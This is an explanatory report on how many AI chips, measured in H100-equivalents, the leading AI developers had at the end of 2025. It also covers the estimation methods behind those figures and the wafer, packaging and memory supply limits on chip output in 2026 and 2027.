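# How many AI chips the leading developers will have in 2026 and 2027, and what that scale implies

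## Units for counting AI chips, and the difference between owning and using them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, where they run research experiments, train new models and answer users' requests. Five American organisations can use the most chips: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). The number of chips each can use limits how large a model it can train, how many ideas its researchers can test and how many customers it can serve.

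Developers rarely publish how many AI chips they have. Outsiders infer the number from chip makers' revenue, the electricity that data centres can draw, cloud spending and satellite images. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of who buys, owns and uses AI chips. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* put the world total at roughly 15 million "H100-equivalents" delivered to customers over the previous several years. This figure counts deliveries and uses the Nvidia H100 as its unit, and the total would be quite different if it counted something else or used another unit.

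### Why a count of chips is not enough

Running a neural network takes a very long series of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Dean (2025) points out in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, that most of these calculations can run in parallel. An AI chip therefore has many small arithmetic units working at once. Its speed is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it completes per second.

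A headline such as "one million chips" means little by itself because chip speeds differ so much. Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's rated speed, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), while one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems has about two and a half times the H100's speed.

The word "chip" is also ambiguous. Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Each finished Blackwell package holds two dies, so Epoch AI notes that the usual count, which is of packages, was three million. "GB200" strictly means a board with two GPUs, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 of these boards, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, however, an industry source that mentions 50,000 GB200 chips usually means 50,000 GPUs. Nvidia called the rack for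 its next generation, Rubin, NVL144 and then, as Lockwood records, went back to NVL72. Anyone who reads both numbers as chip counts will be wrong by a factor of two about one of them.

### The H100-equivalent

To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP per second)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is rated at roughly 4,600 teraFLOP per second, about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). For older chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. It chose the H100 as the unit because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and the 8-bit format because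 it believes major laboratories now commonly train and run models that way.

Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the numbers. These speeds are double those that apply to most work. The H100's advertised speed is 3,958 teraFLOP per second, but its speed without sparsity is 1,979. Dividing another chip's sparse speed by 1,979 to convert it to H100 equivalents therefore counts that chip twice.

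The unit is a ratio of rated chip speeds, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls an imperfect proxy. Its first weakness is that the ratio can depend on the number format. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, and most chips can process twice as many of them per second. When two chips both follow that rule, the ratio between them is the same in either format, which is why Epoch AI considers the choice unimportant in most cases. The H100 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips follow the rule in *Chip Specifications*, a table from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, but two of the newest designs do not. *Trainium3 Architecture*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists 2,517 teraFLOP per second at 8 bits and only 671 at 16. Nvidia's figures for Rubin work out to 17,500 and 4,000. In the comparison below, the Trainium2 speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3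 AI accelerator*, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100s, counted at 8 bits | H100s, counted at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 667 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 671 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
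| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 4,000 | 8.84 | 4.04 |

A Trainium3 is faster than an H100 at 8-bit precision but much slower at 16-bit, where it is hardly faster than the Trainium2 it replaces. The choice of format makes little difference to counts of stocks at the end of 2025, which consist mostly of older designs. It matters more for forecasts of 2027, because a Rubin chip is equivalent to nearly nine H100s at 8-bit precision and four at 16-bit.

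An 8-bit unit, however, understates what Blackwell chips can do, because they can also calculate in 4 bits and the H100 cannot. The choice of format can greatly affect policy arguments. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would hold between 21 and 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether one counts Blackwell chips at 4 bits or at 8.

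The second weakness of the H100e is that it doesn't account for differences in memory. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so the speed of that reading often limits how fast the model can write. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same arithmetic speed, so each counts as exactly 1 H100e. But SemiAnalysis lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 141 for the H200, and the H200 reads its memory about 40% faster. IFP says the two chips use the same logic die, but the H200's extra memory makes it better at inference (running a finished model). Dean uses a similar unit for his forecast but switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

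The formula does not include networking. A B200 in an ordinary server and a GPU in a GB200 rack differ by only about 10% in rated speed, but the B200 has fast links to seven other GPUs, while the GPU in the rack has fast links to 71. The whole rack can therefore work almost as one large chip with 13.4 terabytes of memory. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain, and its size affects how well very large models run.

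The unit also doesn't measure how much of the chips' peak speed is used. Real workloads reach only part of it, because processors wait for data or for each other. Dean assumes 40% for training. On that assumption, a million H100e do as much arithmetic as 400,000 H100s running at peak speed. Two developers with equal stocks could therefore get rather different amounts of computation from them, and no published stock estimate would show the difference.

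### Power as a second unit

Many companies describe their capacity in megawatts or gigawatts without saying how many chips they have. Outsiders can observe power more easily than chips, because permits list generators and satellite images show cooling equipment. Converting power into a number of chips requires knowing what the power figure covers and which chips use that power.

IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment: the chips, the servers around them and the network between servers. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For a GB200, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from 1,833 watts of server power per GPU and adds 14% for network switches and other shared equipment, which gives 2,090 watts of IT power. For an H100 the same steps lead from 1,275 to 1,453 watts. As a cross-check, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the H100's all-in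 power at 1,370 watts, some 6% lower. Compute per megawatt of IT power follows by division:

- H100: 1,000,000 W ÷ 1,453 W × 1.00 H100e = about 688 H100e per megawatt
- GB200: 1,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W × 2.53 H100e = about 1,211 H100e per megawatt

A GB200 draws 44% more power than an H100 and performs 153% more operations. A megawatt of H100s therefore comes to about 690 H100e, and a megawatt of GB200s to about 1,200. Epoch AI's figures for other fleets lie in between, at 754 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2 and about 1,009 for Google's recent TPUs. Nvidia's specification for Rubin puts 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, which would be about 3,500 H100e per megawatt, but much of that gain comes from Rubin's 8-bit speed, which the table above shows is out of proportion to its 16-bit speed. A developer that doubles its power capacity while moving to newer chips will more than double its compute,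 so growth in gigawatts understates growth in H100e.

Peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud and internet companies (the hyperscalers) and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. In July 2026 the 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. If "one gigawatt" means facility power at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, only 714 megawatts reach the computing equipment, and a site filled with H100s has about 490,000 H100e. A site with a gigawatt of IT power filled with GB200s has about two and a half times as many H100e, though it could also be described as "one gigawatt".

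Companies often don't specify which kind of power they mean. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 without saying whether this was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that it meant IT power, partly because 1.9 GW of facility power would imply a surprisingly small stock of just over one million H100e. Epoch AI's own pages also need careful reading, because its data-centre database first used facility power as its main figure and now uses IT power. Data centres draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so estimating the number of chips from measured electricity consumption gives a figure that is too low.

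### Sold, operating, owned, used and contracted

With the unit fixed, there remains the question of which chips to include. Reports regularly mix up five quantities.

A chip counts as sold once its maker has booked the revenue. Nvidia and its rivals do this on delivery, which may be to a server assembler rather than a data centre. Epoch AI bases its ownership figures mostly on these sales, so they include chips that are still in crates or in unfinished data centres. They also include most old chips, because Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for retirements. It expects these to be small compared with the growth in new deliveries.

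Operating chips are those that are installed and switched on. Chips start running weeks or months after they are sold, so when a company's stock is growing fast, a large share of it is not yet in use. If the stock triples every year and each chip takes three months to install, about 76% (3^(-1/4)) of the chips the company has bought are running. In Epoch AI's model, the median estimate of this share for Google at the end of 2025 is 69%, with a range from 55% to 88%.

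Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, according to who controls the hardware. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors, and some serve as collateral for loans. When a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. These tables therefore list OpenAI and Anthropic as owning almost no chips, although both are among the largest users in the world. Google and Meta own very large fleets but give only part of them to their frontier AI laboratories. The rest goes to advertising systems, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

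Chips used are those a developer has at its disposal, whether rented or owned. This number affects what the developer can train, and it can change suddenly without any chips being moved. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. The number of chips sold, the number operating and the number SpaceX owned stayed the same, but SpaceXAI had fewer chips to use and Anthropic had more. Adding a table of chips by owner to a table of chips by user would count those chips twice. Epoch AI counts chips as used if they are available to the developer, so some may be idle at times.

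Contracted capacity is a promise of future chips. During 2025 Meta signed several large cloud deals, including one with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion that runs to the end of 2031. Epoch AI thinks that little of the capacity from these deals was running by the end of 2025. From CoreWeave's accounts, it infers that in early 2026 Meta was paying at most about a third of the CoreWeave deal's full annual rate. Plans are even weaker evidence than contracts. For example, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Contracts and plans can help estimate the stock of chips at the delivery date, if construction keeps to schedule, but are of very little use for estimating the stock on the day they are announced.

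None of the five is a stock of "training chips", because the same GPU can test a research idea, join a training run and answer customers at different times of the day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Some chips suit one job better, as the memory of the H200 shows, but contracts often restrict their use more than the hardware does. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer earns money from those chips but may have no right to move them to research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such chips changes its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

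## How many chips each developer had at the end of 2025

Any forecast for 2026 or 2027 has to start from the number of chips each developer already had. The most detailed public estimates for December 2025 are Epoch AI's, published in September 2026. They count the chips each developer used rather than the chips it owned. Most of the 2024 figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's documentation, and the last column is calculated.

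| Developer | Dec 2024, median (H100e) | Dec 2025, median (H100e) | Dec 2025, 90% interval (H100e) | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
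| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

Some intervals are wider than others because the evidence behind them is weaker. SpaceXAI kept nearly all its chips on two well-documented sites, and OpenAI has published its power capacity. The main source for Anthropic is a competitor's estimate. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's frontier models, outsiders have to guess how the parent company divides its chips.

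### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that has disclosed its capacity year by year. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. She wanted to show that OpenAI's revenue follows its compute, and did not list its sites or chips. The rounding matters most for 2023, when 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so the 9.5-fold growth over two years could be as little as 7-fold or as much as 13-fold. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's published chart to try to get more precise values, but found that OpenAI had apparently drawn them from the rounded numbers.

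To convert OpenAI's total of 1.9 GW into a number of chips, Epoch AI first allows for up to 50 MW of rounding error in either direction and a factor of between 0.9 and 1.2 for other errors in the total.

To cover the 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, it divides the figure in those cases by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. After both corrections, the median is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW. It gives two reasons for preferring IT power: the industry usually quotes it, and facility power would imply a surprisingly small stock of just over a million H100e. The second reason holds only at the top of the PUE range. Dividing 1.74 million by 1.7 gives 1.02 million, but dividing by 1.37, the middle of the range, gives 1.27 million.

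Epoch AI then estimates which chips drew this power. OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that old chips stayed in the fleet and that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, weighted by power. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that draw 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s.

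Chips sold in the autumn may not be running by December, so Epoch AI uses the sales mix from half a quarter to two quarters earlier. Because Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, a longer lag means that OpenAI had fewer of them at the end of 2025 and got less computing speed from each megawatt. Uncertainty about the lag can lower the estimate by 17% or raise it by 16%.

Dividing each chip generation's total power by the power one chip draws gives the number of chips, which Epoch AI converts into H100e. The last column in this table is calculated from the disclosed power.

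| End of year | Disclosed power (GW) | Median estimate (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years while its H100e grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. The total could range from about 1.28 million H100e, if all 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 went to H100s, to about 1.96 million, if it all went to GB200s.

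Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the stock, and repeats this many times. The central estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI (2026) says that some of the ranges involve guesswork, so the interval, unlike a survey's margin of error, reflects the researchers' judgement and would not cover kinds of error they had not thought of.

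### Checking the estimate against OpenAI's cloud bill

Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's chip stock from its cloud computing spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Annual totals don't directly show the spending rate at the end of each year, so Epoch AI infers it from the growth between the two years. It then divides the annualized rate by the price of an H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year.

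If its spending grew smoothly by a factor of 2.4 a year, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. At that level of spending, Epoch AI's median of 1.64 million H100e corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour. The power-method figures below differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run of the random sampling.

| | Power method (H100e) | Spending method (H100e) |
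|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5× | 3.2× |

For 2025 the two medians are within 6% of each other. Their agreement is fairly good evidence, because a mistake in OpenAI's power figure would not also appear in its bills. But it doesn't settle whether that figure means IT or facility power, since the spending interval includes 1.27 million.

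For 2024, the spending method gives a result 32% higher than the power method. On the same assumption of smooth growth, it implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour at the end of that year. The methods would agree if OpenAI was paying about $3, or if its spending was still low in December 2024 and rose steeply afterwards. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly. The choice of method affects extrapolations of OpenAI's growth, because its chip stock grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method but only 3.2-fold by the spending method.

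Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 provides a rougher check. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, generated a meaningful part of Nvidia's revenue through purchases of cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, which would mean OpenAI was using about 13% of them. That share is consistent with Nvidia's wording, but many other shares would be too.

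### Why the evidence on Anthropic disagrees

Anthropic has not published its capacity. The figure Epoch AI relies on most comes from a memo OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026. The newsletter writer taekim reviewed the memo in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and reported that OpenAI put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW and its own at 1.9 GW. Quartz (2026) gives the same numbers, crediting Bloomberg and CNBC. OpenAI was trying to convince investors that it was ahead, so it had a reason to choose a low figure for Anthropic. Taekim does not say how OpenAI arrived at that figure.

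Epoch AI therefore allows a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, whose lower end also covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at about 754 H100e per megawatt, drew roughly half of the power, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, at about 977, drew the rest. The blend comes to 865:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per megawatt = about 1.19 million H100e

The Trainium2 share is uncertain, but it affects the estimate less than total power does. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million.

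Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a smaller stock. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. If its stock had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's interval. In OpenAI's memo, Anthropic has 74% as much power as OpenAI. To explain the difference, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that its Trainium and TPU chips may be cheaper for the same speed, or that the companies may count their costs differently.

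Anthropic's IPO filing, made public in October 2026, supports the idea that growth came late in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $2.33 billion in the first half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The research firm Sacra gives a figure of $4.38 billion for the first nine months, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for the whole year. If all three figures cover the same expense, Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion, or 40% of the year's total, in the last three months.

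The filing also allows an estimate of Anthropic's spending rate at the turn of the year. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Tom's Hardware), gives $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first. The average of the quarters on either side of the new year implies a rate of around $12.5 billion a year, roughly half of OpenAI's $24 billion.

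At that rate, a stock of 1.19 million H100e would have cost Anthropic $1.20 per H100e-hour. This is cheap but plausible, as Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 for the long contracts that Meta signed in 2025. At the $1.70 that OpenAI seems to have paid, Anthropic would have had about 840,000 H100e, almost exactly at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The new figures therefore bring the cloud bill much closer to the memo, though they point to the lower half of the interval. Spending on chips alone was probably a little lower, because CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* lists data-centre rent and energy bills among Anthropic's computing costs. The filing can't replace the memo, since Tom's Hardware found that it gives neither capacity in gigawatts nor a breakdown by chip type.

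The physical evidence comes from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, held around 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e. A Mississippi site with another 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips on the two campuses. This is a minimum for Anthropic's total, because it also rented Nvidia GPUs and TPUs elsewhere. If the total of 1.19 million H100e is right, another 500,000 to 700,000 H100e were at sites that nobody has individually located.

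Anthropic's stock of chips grew nearly sixfold in 2025 according to the median estimates, but Epoch AI estimated the 2024 figure from spending and the 2025 figure mainly from power. This change of method could make the estimates overstate or understate the growth.

The comparison with OpenAI also counts the two companies' chips somewhat differently. Epoch AI includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers, about 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e. Counting both companies the same way would make OpenAI's lead larger.

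### Laboratories inside larger companies

SpaceXAI's total is the easiest to estimate because Epoch AI can count its chips almost building by building. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) and 30,000 Blackwells, which together equal 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, which equal another 278,000 H100e. Satellite images suggest that the second phase wasn't running in January 2026, but Epoch AI puts the chance that part of it was already running in December at one in three.

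Rented and smaller sites add between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI infers this from SpaceX's accounts, which suggest that cloud spending of $1 billion to $2 billion a year is plausible. At $2 an hour each, that pays for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e. The total in Epoch AI's documentation is 635,000 H100e, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000, compared with 615,000 in its launch announcement.

Google DeepMind's chip count is harder to estimate, although Google's total is fairly well known. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owned around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world's stock. Using Epoch AI's figure of 69% for the share of chips running, about 3.42 million of these were in operation. DeepMind shared them with Google Cloud's customers and Google's other products, including the recommender systems that select advertisements and videos.

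The firmest evidence on the split is a statement by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. It is unclear whether she meant half of the power, the money or the computing speed. Some of the cloud half also counts towards DeepMind, because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's language model. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

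0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46% of 3.42 million, or about 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates how much of the cloud half served Gemini's business customers by comparing Google with Anthropic. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did, yet it ran all of its inference on fewer than a million H100e. Gemini's business customers therefore presumably needed fewer than a million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the cloud half.

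Epoch AI estimates the internal half from Alphabet's accounts. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google mostly uses its own TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so an H100e-hour probably costs it less than a dollar. If half of the $16.8 billion went on compute, it would cover around a million H100e for research alone, and Gemini's consumer products would need more. Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high.

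SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's total compute to DeepMind's training, which is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement. If half went to Google Cloud and 40% to training, only 10% was left to run Gemini for consumers, search, advertising and everything else. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

Epoch AI has little evidence about DeepMind's share of Google's running chips, so its estimate ranges from 32% to 67%. Even if Google was running exactly 3.42 million H100e, the estimate for DeepMind would still range from 1.1 to 2.3 million. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in the table is therefore very uncertain. If the estimates for the two developers are treated as independent and roughly lognormal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more chips.

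Epoch AI estimates Meta's chips in much the same way. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, about a fifth of them from AMD, and about 1.72 million were running. A large part of these ran the recommender systems that support Meta's advertising business, which is worth more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81% that it calls "vibe-sy". That gives 890,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 that Meta may have rented, although it sees a 25% chance that Meta was not yet renting any.

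Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its "core business", as opposed to generative AI. The laboratory's share of the AI spending could still be more than half, because the core business also buys things that have nothing to do with AI. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of capital expenditure goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If the 30% that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, the core business's remaining 21% goes to recommender systems. That is 30% of the AI spending, which leaves 70% for generative AI.

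Other clues suggest a more even split. Industry commentators guessed in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to the laboratory. Later that year Meta moved sharply towards frontier AI and hired many researchers, which could have raised the laboratory's share by December.

### The five developers' share of the world total

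The world's AI companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of about 15 million in January 2026. That figure may have missed the last quarter's sales, since the newer series shows about 16 million at the end of September 2025.

Epoch AI doesn't know how many of the 20 million were running. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were running in December, the number companies had bought by September. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running. The best evidence on the lag comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which in May 2025 reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by the end of the year reported only weeks. The full wait is longer for chips that go to a server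 assembler first. Early in 2025, overheating racks also kept many GB200s out of service for months after delivery.

Assuming the same delay between sale and use for every chip can underestimate how many chips are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If the total number of chips sold triples every year, 56% of them would be running, compared with 33% if every chip waited a year.

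The medians for the five developers add up to 6.13 million H100e. The shares below are calculated from them.

| World total, end of 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million sold | 9% | 18% | 31% |
| 16 million running (one-quarter lag) | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| 12 million running (two-quarter lag) | 15% | 30% | 51% |

The developers' figures leave out chips that were still waiting to be installed, so it is fairer to compare them with the number of chips running worldwide. But the resulting 51% is too high, because the worldwide total of 12 million assumes a two-quarter installation lag, while the median estimates for Google and Meta assume a shorter one. With the lowest running shares that Epoch AI considers likely, 55% for Google and 62% for Meta, the five developers had about 5.6 million H100e running, or 47% of the total. This agrees with Epoch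 AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs used only around 15%. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest of the world's chips. It thinks smaller language model developers used many of them, as did companies that run openly available models or build AI for video, biology and robotics.

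The five developers' combined share of all chips sold rose from about 22% at the end of 2024 to 31% a year later. Their combined stock roughly quadrupled, from about 1.5 million H100e to 6.1 million, while the world's stock tripled. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are even rougher than those for 2025.

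## How many AI chips the world can make in 2026 and 2027

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. How many more they can buy by the end of 2027 depends on a chain of suppliers. A foundry prints processors on silicon wafers, memory makers supply stacks of fast memory, a packaging plant joins the two into one chip, and assemblers build the chips into servers and racks. Extra capacity at one step doesn't help if another step is already at its limit.

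### Processors

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors, and Dean puts its market share at about 90%. TSMC's manufacturing processes have names such as N5 and N3, with lower numbers for smaller transistors. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a process from the N5 family, and Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chips to move to N3.

In his April 2025 forecast, Dean did not think wafer supply would limit AI chip production before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, and some of those production lines were reportedly running at only 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of N5 and N3 capacity in 2027. That figure excludes new production lines, which were adding about 15% a year. After 2027, he expected wafer supply to become the limit and slow growth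 in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

However, a combined share can hide a shortage in one process. If Rubin and its competitors all need N3, N3 capacity can run out while N5 capacity is still available. Nvidia also plans to sell many more central processors (CPUs), which need advanced wafers. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, expects CPU revenue to more than double in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

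Chip production also depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. The Europe 2031 forecast, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's position in AI and builds on Dean's work, assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. In theory, the chips they produce from 2026 onwards could draw a total of 780 to 870 GW. The forecast puts AI compute at about 370 GW in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Adding that 340 GW would take about 40% of the machines' theoretical output. This is an average over several years, so supply could still be tighter in a given year.

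### Packaging and memory

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging with its CoWoS technology. When Dean wrote, AI chips already took most of TSMC's packaging capacity, which had reportedly grown 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. TSMC planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double its capacity each year, but he divided this growth by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make, giving an estimate of about 1.65-fold a year.

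He used the same numbers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips called DRAM. HBM output had also grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix, a South Korean company with about 60% of the market, was projecting 1.6-fold growth in demand. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make around 90% of all DRAM, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by the chief technology officer of the broker EXANTE.

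Faster chips have only slightly reduced the memory needed per unit of computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each GPU in a GB200 rack has about 186 gigabytes and 2.53 times the H100's speed, which comes to 74 gigabytes per H100e, only 8% less than the H100. As long as memory per H100e falls this slowly, HBM output has to grow almost as fast as chip output measured in H100e. Rubin may need less memory per H100e because its 8-bit speed is very high.

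In 2026 memory has been the scarcest part of the chain. The research firm TrendForce estimates that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93–98% in the first quarter, according to TechRadar. Memory makers had moved production to HBM and server memory, which earn more, leaving less for everything else. SK Hynix has warned that HBM shortages may last until 2030. Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* that customers have committed to more than 75% of Micron's shipments for fiscal 2027, and that Micron's managers told investors they could not see when supply and demand would balance.

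New memory factories take years to build and qualify. TrendForce expects most of the near-term growth in supply to come from better processes rather than more wafers. Memory makers also have reason to be cautious, since SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023 when prices collapsed. Micron has outlined more than $250 billion of investment in the United States, but the plan runs to 2035 and will add little supply by the end of 2027.

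### Servers and racks

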